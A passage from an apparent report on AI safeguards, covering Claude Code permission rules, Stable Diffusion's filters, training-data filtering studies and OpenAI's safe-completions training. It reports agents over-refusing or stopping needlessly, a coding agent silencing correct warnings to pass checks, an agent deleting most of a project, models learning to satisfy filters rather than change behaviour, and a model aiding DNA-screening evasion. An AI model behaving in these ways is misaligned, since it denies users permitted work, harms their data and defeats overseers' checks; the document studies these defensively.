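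So the first prediction holds. Narrow rules are available, but they often don't save much work. A rule that allows one particular test command helps only when the agent runs exactly that command. An agent that solves problems by writing short Python programs runs a different command each time, so the user keeps getting prompts. A rule that allows all Python commands stops these prompts, but the user may only have wanted to stop approving harmless calculations.

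Yan's third group of participants shows that people don't always want broad exemptions. Before the simulated day began, these 35 people set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Of their 140 rules, 114 told the assistant to ask each time, 16 said "never", and only 10 said "allow".

These participants made their choices before seeing any prompts, and the categories named consequences anyone would worry about. Claude Code's users usually choose in the middle of a task, after many prompts, and nothing in a rule about "python" shows that it also covers deleting files. This suggests that people grant broad exemptions mainly because repeated questions wear them down. Even then, 22% of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey refused to give blanket permission.

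Broad exemptions have led to damage. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of their 290 reports. One user of Cursor, another programming agent, switched off its protection against deleting files so the agent could remove some duplicates, and it later deleted 90% of the project. As with the complaints about Gemini, such reports can't show how often this happens.

There is less evidence for the second prediction. Anthropic hasn't published how long allow-rules last or how many are no longer needed, although it could count the rules that haven't matched a command for several months.

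Auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. But it leaves them in the user's settings, and they take effect again when the user changes to another mode. For example, a developer might have allowed all Python commands in the spring and used auto mode since August. If the developer then switches to manual approval to check every step of a delicate change to a live database, the old rule applies again, and the agent can run any Python program without asking for approval.

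## Stable Diffusion: from a removable filter to filtered training data

Anthropic decides which of Claude Code's checks its users can switch off. The makers of Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into images, gave up that kind of control in August 2022, when they released it as an open-weight model that people could run on their own computers. Three months later they released a new version, having removed suspected sexual images from its training data.

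### A checker that anyone could leave out

The first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images from the web. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, by CompVis, the Munich research group that led the work, warns that this collection contains adult material and is "not fit for product use" without further safety measures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes one such measure, a classifier that came with the software. It was on by default, and users could adjust its settings.

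The classifier checked only finished images. According to a model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, it compared each image with a list of unsuitable concepts, each with its own hand-set threshold. As with GitHub Copilot's banned words, the developers hid the list to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) did not use the filter in its experiments, citing its "high false positive rate".

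Anyone who disliked the checker could run the model without it, as the trade publication ActuIA noted at the time. When a company runs a model on its own servers, users receive only the images that pass the filter. With an open-weight model, the user's own computer generates the image and then runs the filter, so the user can turn the filter off. The company also can't add a stronger filter to copies that people have already downloaded.

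Stability AI's licence made users responsible for using the model legally and ethically, but a licence can't stop anyone from making an image. The company's *Stable Safety* describes a similar approach today, in which the company publishes its models' parameters and forbids unlawful or exploitative use of the most capable ones.

An optional filter can still be useful. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a fast.ai forum discussion, someone who ran a Twitter bot that posted AI images wanted to use the checker with version 2.0, but it seemed to be off by default and they couldn't find instructions for adding it.

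### Fewer sexual images, fewer people

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced in November 2022 that the company had filtered adult content out of the training data. A classifier from LAION, the group that assembled the image collection, scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* gives the thresholds:

| Version | Released | Images filtered out as sexual |
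|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2022 | None |
| 2.0 | November 2022 | Those scoring above 0.1 |
| 2.1 | December 2022 | Those scoring above 0.98, in the last stage of training |

The card calls the 0.1 threshold "conservative". If the scores were accurate probabilities, an image with a score of 0.2 had an 80% chance of being harmless, but the filter still removed it from version 2.0's training data.

Some users called the change censorship. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, an online community, argued that "an artist's brush is not blocked from drawing anything". Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, replied that no critic had explained why anyone should publish a model trained on both sexual content and images of children, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*. Such a model may be able to combine the two. A company that runs its own model can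 try to block the resulting images with an output filter, but Stability AI couldn't rely on one, so it removed sexual content from the training data.

Other users complained that the new version was worse at drawing people, even fully clothed ones. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledged that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". For version 2.1, the company loosened the filter to reduce false positives and trained the model further. The smaller model got 220,000 more training steps after 1.4 million with the strict filter. Stability AI said this improved anatomy and hands, and that the looser filter still removed adult content. It didn't publish the share of sexual images that either version of the filter missed.

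The filter probably wasn't the only cause of the bad pictures. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, also blamed the new data's greater emphasis on subjects other than people. The improvement in version 2.1 may be partly due to the extra training. But Stability AI had a reason to play down its own filter's mistakes, so its admission is fairly good evidence that the filter caused much of the problem.

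A filter can do this even if it removes little of the data, because its mistakes aren't spread evenly. A filter against nudity will seldom misclassify a photo of a cathedral, but it may well misclassify one of someone in a swimsuit. Suppose 300 of 1,000 harmless images show people. A filter that wrongly removes 40% of those and 1% of the rest removes less than 13% of the images overall.

### Errors that users can't point to

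When AI Dungeon's filter blocked a mention of an 8-year-old laptop, the player could see which sentence had triggered it, post a screenshot and complain. A false positive in a training-data filter doesn't produce a message. The company discards a harmless photograph before training begins, and months later a user gets a picture with badly drawn hands. The user can't tell which photographs were missing, and restoring any one of them would hardly change the model.

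When a model draws something badly, users can't be sure that a filter is the cause. The model card for version 2.1 still lists poorly drawn faces and people among the model's general limitations. Users of version 2.0 also found that it had become worse at imitating particular artists' styles, and many concluded that Stability AI had removed artists' work from the training data. Creative Bloq quotes one who wrote that the model "can't create something it has never seen before". The company replied that it hadn't removed the artists' images but had changed how the software encodes and retrieves data.

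Users could still report a general pattern, and in this case it worked because many people make pictures of people and could compare the new version with the old one. If a filter removed most photographs of breastfeeding, a few midwives might notice that the model drew it badly, but they would probably assume the subject was just hard to draw.

Text filters also make mistakes that affect some groups more than others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters for training data with three for requests and answers, using sentences from the web that mentioned people's gender or origin. Among sentences that at least one data filter had flagged, a list of sexual words flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender (not transgender) people. All three filters for requests and answers showed a similar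 gap. Developers may therefore remove harmless text about transgender people from a model's training data and then block the model's answers about them, though users can see only that answers are blocked.

Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a data filter had flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so this result doesn't show that the filters' precision was only 11.5%.

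### "Deep Ignorance": a language model that knows less biology

Developers of language models have since tried filtering training data to remove dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same amount of text. They removed documents related to biological weapons from some models' training data but not others'. They measured the result with harmless exam questions on related subjects, such as how viruses spread.

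Their filter began with a list of 6,178 technical terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. In one version, the team removed everything the list flagged. In another, a classifier checked the flagged documents first and sent some of them back. Guessing would score 25% on the biology questions:

| | Unfiltered | Word list only | Word list, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
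| Biology questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Biology questions, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

The researchers hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer, and the filtered models did no better than guessing. These models still scored above 25% on multiple-choice questions, which may be because such questions can give clues to the answer. Performance on the general tests hardly changed. Even the more elaborate filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

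On test documents, the word list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Its precision was probably much lower on ordinary web pages, where it flagged 8.4% of documents, or about 35 million. When the team removed only the flagged documents that the classifier scored at 0.5 or higher, the share removed fell to 0.94%. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents the word list flagged were harmless.

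Developers would soon abandon a code analyzer with a record like that. A data filter with the same record can do little damage if the harmless text it removes resembles plenty of text that remains. Stability AI's filter did more visible damage because so many of its mistakes involved one subject that users cared about. O'Brien and colleagues' filter may have done similar damage on a narrow subject that the general tests don't cover. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much data could affect the model in ways that standard tests miss.

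Wrongly discarding text may also become more harmful to model performance. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models trained with enough computing power benefit even from text that developers usually discard as low quality. The paper is about quality filters, not safety filters, but a safety filter's false positives are also text that the model could have learned from.

### Anthropic applies its classifier to the training data

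In the same month, Anthropic published a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored every document in the training data with a classifier of the same type as the company's Constitutional Classifiers. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold, trained a model on the rest and compared it with a model trained on the same number of unfiltered documents.

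At the threshold Anthropic chose, its filter lowered the model's score on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter cut the score above chance by a third. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' word list achieved a cut of about 42% on their multiple-choice questions, though the tests and models differed. Anthropic's filter caused no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics or ordinary science. When the team filtered more aggressively, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the target.

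Chen and colleagues had compared several classifiers on test documents written by a language model. The most accurate one took too much compute to run on all the training data, so they tried it as a second check on documents the chosen classifier had flagged. The resulting model did slightly *better* on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the test documents were too unlike real web pages. A company might learn of this mistake in an output filter from its users, but with a data filter it has to train a model to find out.

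### Removing words instead of documents

Harmful and harmless material often appear in the same document. An article about a hydroponic farm, for example, might mention salmonella once. A document filter must keep or discard the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes.

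A language model learns by predicting each token in a text and adjusting its parameters when the prediction is wrong. Rathi and Radford wanted to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology. They used a small classifier to label the tokens about medicine, then skipped the adjustment for those tokens. In a stricter version, they also replaced the tokens with a blank marker. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities.

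An unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with the stricter version. To match document filtering, it needed about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They lost a little ability in biology, and the researchers detected no loss in other subjects.

Here too, a stricter threshold removes more medical text but makes the model worse at everything else. Larger models can partly make up for this by learning more from the text that remains. But they may also learn more from the medical text that the filter misses, so Rathi and Radford caution that filtering could become less effective in models much larger than theirs.

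The filtered models often gave wrong answers, rather than no answer, to the researchers' everyday health questions. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease. These mistakes could harm an honest user more than a blocked answer would, because the user may believe them.

Training the model to decline such questions can make the gap visible. After the same refusal training, the models with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. But the researchers had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models' internal activity. A developer who removed both subjects would find it hard to make the model treat them differently.

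### Supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt

Filtering the training data determines what a model remembers, but the model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. An AI agent that can search the web may therefore find much of what the filter removed.

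O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage can also read it without the model's help. This is less reassuring if the passage is hard to understand and the model can explain it. Their experiment doesn't resolve this, because they wrote the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them using the summary. A second safeguard, which trains the model to scramble its processing of dangerous biology, did stop the models from using the summaries.

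Further training can also restore removed knowledge, but this takes much more work than undoing safeguards added after training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made recovery even harder by actively suppressing medical knowledge during the original training.

### Has the check moved to where the fault is made?

Google's experience suggested that a reliable check should move to the point where the fault is introduced. Stability AI moved its main check from the finished image to the training data, but mainly because the people who ran the model could remove an output filter. The new check wasn't reliable either, and unlike Google with its compiler checks, Stability AI corrected it only after users complained about the finished model.

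A data filter's mistakes are also harder for users to deal with than those of Google's safe-coding libraries. Developers using the libraries can see which line caused the problem and rewrite it. An artist whose model draws hands badly gets no explanation and may have to switch models.

Companies that run their own models have tended to filter training data in addition to outputs, rather than instead of them. Ten months after Chen and colleagues published their study, Anthropic released Fable 5 with output filters that covered more of biology than before. O'Brien and colleagues recommend using data filtering alongside other safeguards, as do Rathi and Radford. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Beam, a recent language model, removed sexual content and sensitive personal data before training and then trained the model separately for safety.

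How far data filtering can replace an output filter depends on the harm. Filtering suits rare, precise knowledge that a model can learn only from a small share of its training data. Some makers of biology models can clearly identify which data to remove. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) explains that the genomes used to train Evo 2 excluded those of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. In cybersecurity, there may be no clear line between harmful and harmless data, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem.

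Data filtering seems to work less well against bad behaviour that takes no special knowledge, such as writing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training, perhaps because they had learned less about what to avoid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering works better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

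A company that keeps control of its model can reduce how much filtering hinders honest specialists. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and vetted users an unfiltered one, much as Anthropic offers Fable and Mythos with different safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving everyone the same filtered model but letting trusted users connect it to a database of the missing knowledge. Both arrangements help only specialists who know that something is missing. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had said about filtering their training data and found that none had given precise details of what they removed.

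## GPT-5: from trained refusals to safer answers

Removing training data limits a model's knowledge, whereas refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model when not to use it. OpenAI had long trained the models behind ChatGPT to either answer a request in full or refuse it. With GPT-5, in August 2025, the company began to reward partial answers as well.

### How a model learns to refuse

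Refusal training usually has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example requests with ideal responses and adjust its parameters so that it is more likely to give those responses. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Under OpenAI's earlier method, the safety part of the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

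Unlike a word list, a model trained this way can use context. It can tell a nurse how much of a painkiller is dangerous, and decline to answer the same question from someone who has just written about wanting to hurt a relative.

But a trained refusal is recorded only as another answer, so the company has to search its conversations to find it. A filter can log each block with its category and score, which lets its maker check the log for mistakes. The maker can also change a filter's threshold in minutes, while changing what a model refuses generally means training and testing it again. Adding written instructions at the start of each conversation is quicker than retraining, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes, in a passage on flattery, that such instructions affect a model's answers less than training does.

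Retraining can also have side effects. In OpenAI's tests, the fast version of GPT-5 handled requests about wrongdoing more safely than its predecessor, GPT-4o, but handled threatening hate speech less safely. The company credited the new training method for the improvement on wrongdoing.

A more basic weakness of the older method was that it taught models to judge the user's apparent intent, which is a poor guide when both a display technician and a bomb maker might ask the same question. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates this with a question about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training, gave complete instructions when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused to help at all when the user asked for the same information more bluntly.

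GPT-5 withheld the technical details even when the request was worded more politely, and told the user it was doing so. It then suggested relevant safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

### Scoring the answer instead of the request

OpenAI calls the new method "safe-completions". In the first stage, the developers give a model a request and the safety policy for that subject, and tell it to consult the policy before answering. They record its reasoning and answer, and use a second model to filter out unsafe examples. They then train the model on the remaining examples with the policy removed, so it learns to apply the policy without being shown it. The examples include full answers, partial answers that leave out operational detail, and refusals that give a short reason and suggest alternatives.

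The main change comes in the second stage. One grader scores how helpful the response is (h) and another how well it complies with the safety policy (s), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

A response can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly or offering a useful alternative.

Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars with keyless entry. The person may be a worried owner or a thief. With invented scores, three possible answers would compare as follows:

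| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Step-by-step instructions, with equipment | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| A general explanation, with advice on protecting the car | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |

The model learns to explain that thieves can relay the signal from a key inside the house, and that a shielded pouch blocks it. This gives the owner nearly everything they need while telling a thief little that newspapers haven't already reported. Under a simple version of the old method, a grader who had marked the request as one to refuse would have rewarded only the first answer. If the grader had marked it as acceptable, they might have rewarded the instructions as much as the overview.

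Because OpenAI multiplies the two ratings, the instructions score about an eighth as much as the overview. If it averaged them instead, the instructions would score 0.5, more than half of the overview's 0.85.

However, the product doesn't make the policy an absolute limit. If a little more detail raises the overview's helpfulness to 0.8 and lowers its safety score to 0.95, the reward rises from 0.70 to 0.76 even though the answer slightly breaks the policy. In general, extra detail raises the reward whenever it increases h by a larger proportion than it reduces s. How often this happens depends on how much the safety grader deducts for small violations.

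OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to suit the method. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for something illegal, and is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. Intent still counts when it is obvious. If someone announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give them even general information that it would give to others.

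Fable 5's hidden limits showed that users may think a partial answer is complete if the model doesn't mention what it left out. The helpfulness grader rewards openness about refusals, which should discourage silent omissions, but the formula doesn't require the model to disclose every one.

### Comparison with refusal-trained models

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The models in the first pair resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The second pair, o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5, also differed in many other ways, so the first pair gives cleaner evidence about the method. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, four times per request, and a language model graded the answers.

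In the matched pair, safe-completions made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

The researchers also had people compare answers to 2,000 requests, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. The reviewers didn't know which model had written which answer and didn't see OpenAI's policy:

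| | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. These results fit the prediction, based on Facebook's experience, that people respond better to a check that offers a next step. But the reviewers were judging answers to other people's requests, and someone who needed the withheld information might have been less pleased.

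The gains in helpfulness were also uneven. The model that graded the 9,000 requests used a scale from 1 to 4, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2. In the matched pair, safe-completions raised the average by more than a point on malicious requests but only slightly on harmless ones. So the largest improvement was in how the model refused or redirected people it shouldn't fully help. Some of these people may have had honest intentions, because the grader that sorted the requests tended to label dual-use ones malicious.

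A model's refusals can be improved without changing what it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

Failures under safe-completions were usually milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, in the matched pair, the new method gave unsafe answers slightly more often to malicious requests about wrongdoing, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor. A reward that tolerates small violations might have this effect. Longer, more helpful refusals can also reveal information that a bare refusal would not.

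OpenAI has kept the method in later models. *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same, and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure on difficult conversations. Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all of these tests. The tests deliberately use cases that earlier models handled badly, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

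### Harmless requests that models still refuse

Training can produce false positives just as a filter can. The best-known tests for them use harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 of these, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, and 200 unsafe requests for contrast. OR-Bench, from 2024, has about 80,000 prompts, made by having language models turn harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound risky. Both tests also need unsafe requests, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. The first published results for both tests are for models that companies have long since replaced.

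Results from 2026 vary enormously:

| Requests | Model | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical questions (text only) | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 | 0.0% to 0.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | GPT-5.6 (three versions), Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 1,490 |
| Laboratory protocols | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 106 of 1,490 (7.1%) |
| Harmless biology research prompts | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55 of 60 (91.7%) |

The first row comes from *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), in which Fable 5, with its wide-margin filters, refused far more. The laboratory results are from *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), and the last row is from *RefusalBench* (2026).

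Opus 4.7 probably isn't hundreds of times more cautious than the versions just before and after it, because the tests used different questions. The 60 trials in the last row were also 12 prompts repeated five times, so a model that always refused 11 of the 12 would get exactly this score. Refusal rates also depend on how the prompts are framed. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the full set of RefusalBench prompts, which also includes riskier ones, under the standard framing and 86.7% under another. A filter, rather than the model, may have produced some of the refusals in these tests.

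These results suggest that OpenAI's models now rarely over-refuse requests about ordinary biology. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats, and that it handles harmful requests more safely.

AI agents face a similar choice when deciding whether to act. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models stopped unnecessarily in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and went ahead in 1.0% of those where they should have stopped. About half of the 106 scenarios test for unnecessary stopping, so agents probably stop less often in everyday work. But the gap between the two error rates shows that these models lean heavily towards caution. Always proceeding would have been right in 52.8% of the scenarios, but wrong in every dangerous one.

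### The monitors OpenAI kept

OpenAI added more filters in biology and cybersecurity after GPT-5, which suggests that training had not made them unnecessary. The company treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered additional safeguards. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution.

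With GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that examine the model's internal activity for signs of misuse in sensitive subjects. OpenAI reported that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledged that the safeguards could also hinder honest users. People using ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex could retry a blocked request on a less capable model. This resembles Anthropic's fallback, except that the user has to choose it.

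For Astra, OpenAI describes trained refusals, classifiers that run during the conversation, and a later search for misuse, which can find patterns that a single conversation doesn't reveal. OpenAI also monitors Astra's own actions whenever the model uses outside tools, in case it does something harmful that nobody asked for. This monitoring takes significant computing power.

Training didn't replace these monitors, partly because attackers keep finding new methods. In August 2025, GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe answers to at least 99.5% of a set of known jailbreaks. On a newer set about cybersecurity, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. The gap between Sol and Astra probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak tests by attacking earlier models.

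Even a model that resists 91.5% of attempts is weak protection against someone who can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would get through at least once about 83% of the time (1 − 0.915²⁰). An outside classifier can stop some of the attempts that succeed against the model, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps trying.

Training can also fail without any attack. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested whether a model would help someone evade the safety checks that companies run on orders for custom DNA (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It had found that earlier OpenAI models refused every such request even with the biology classifiers off, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%. With the classifiers on, the system blocked every request.

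In some cases the model replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio warns that a user could apply the same advice to a dangerous sequence. A grader that scores one answer at a time could easily miss this risk, because the answer looks like a safe partial one. It isn't known whether safe-completion training caused the behaviour.

SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October and received updated versions to test a week later. With the classifiers off, the new version refused every request. According to SecureBio, the versions it tested shared the same underlying model, so OpenAI may not have needed to retrain it. Astra's training had already included a way to make its refusals stricter for users whom OpenAI flags as high-risk. A company that builds in this kind of control during training may be able to adjust refusals almost as quickly as it can adjust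 a filter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after finding that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks.

The classifiers made up for the model's weaknesses in this case, but SecureBio also wants the model to refuse harmful requests without them. An attacker may get past the classifiers, or a company may turn them off for trusted customers, leaving only the model's own refusals.

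### Training on a filter's verdicts

A company with both a model and a filter might train the model until the filter stops flagging it. The main objection is that the model can learn to pass the filter without dropping the behaviour, and the filter then no longer works as an independent check. In the suppression case, a coding agent likewise passed its checks by silencing correct warnings.

One option is to base the reward on separate labels instead of the filter's verdicts. The labels come from people or from a grader that applies the written policy, as in safe-completions. This avoids training the model to get past the filter, but the model may still learn to exploit the graders, particularly if they score a cautious tone higher than a safe answer.

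The other solution is to keep at least one check out of training. Suppose a company has two filters that make different mistakes, and trains the model using only the first. If flags from both fall by 90%, the model has probably changed its behaviour. If the first filter's flags fall by 90% and the second's hardly change, the model has probably learned to satisfy the first filter. A company that used both in training couldn't tell these outcomes apart.

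OpenAI applies the same principle to its tests. Half of the fixed jailbreak prompts for Astra came from an automated attacker that had supplied no training data, and the company also kept the attackers it used for longer conversations out of training. The human reviewers in Yuan and colleagues' study provided a similar check on the graders because they judged safety without seeing the policy. In the matched pair, they rated the new method about as safe as the old one and clearly more helpful, so the model hadn't merely learned to score well with its graders.

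A held-back check can still lose its value if developers train many versions of a model and always release the one that scores best on it, because they gradually select for models that satisfy that check too. They can slow this down by using the check rarely and replacing it from time to time.
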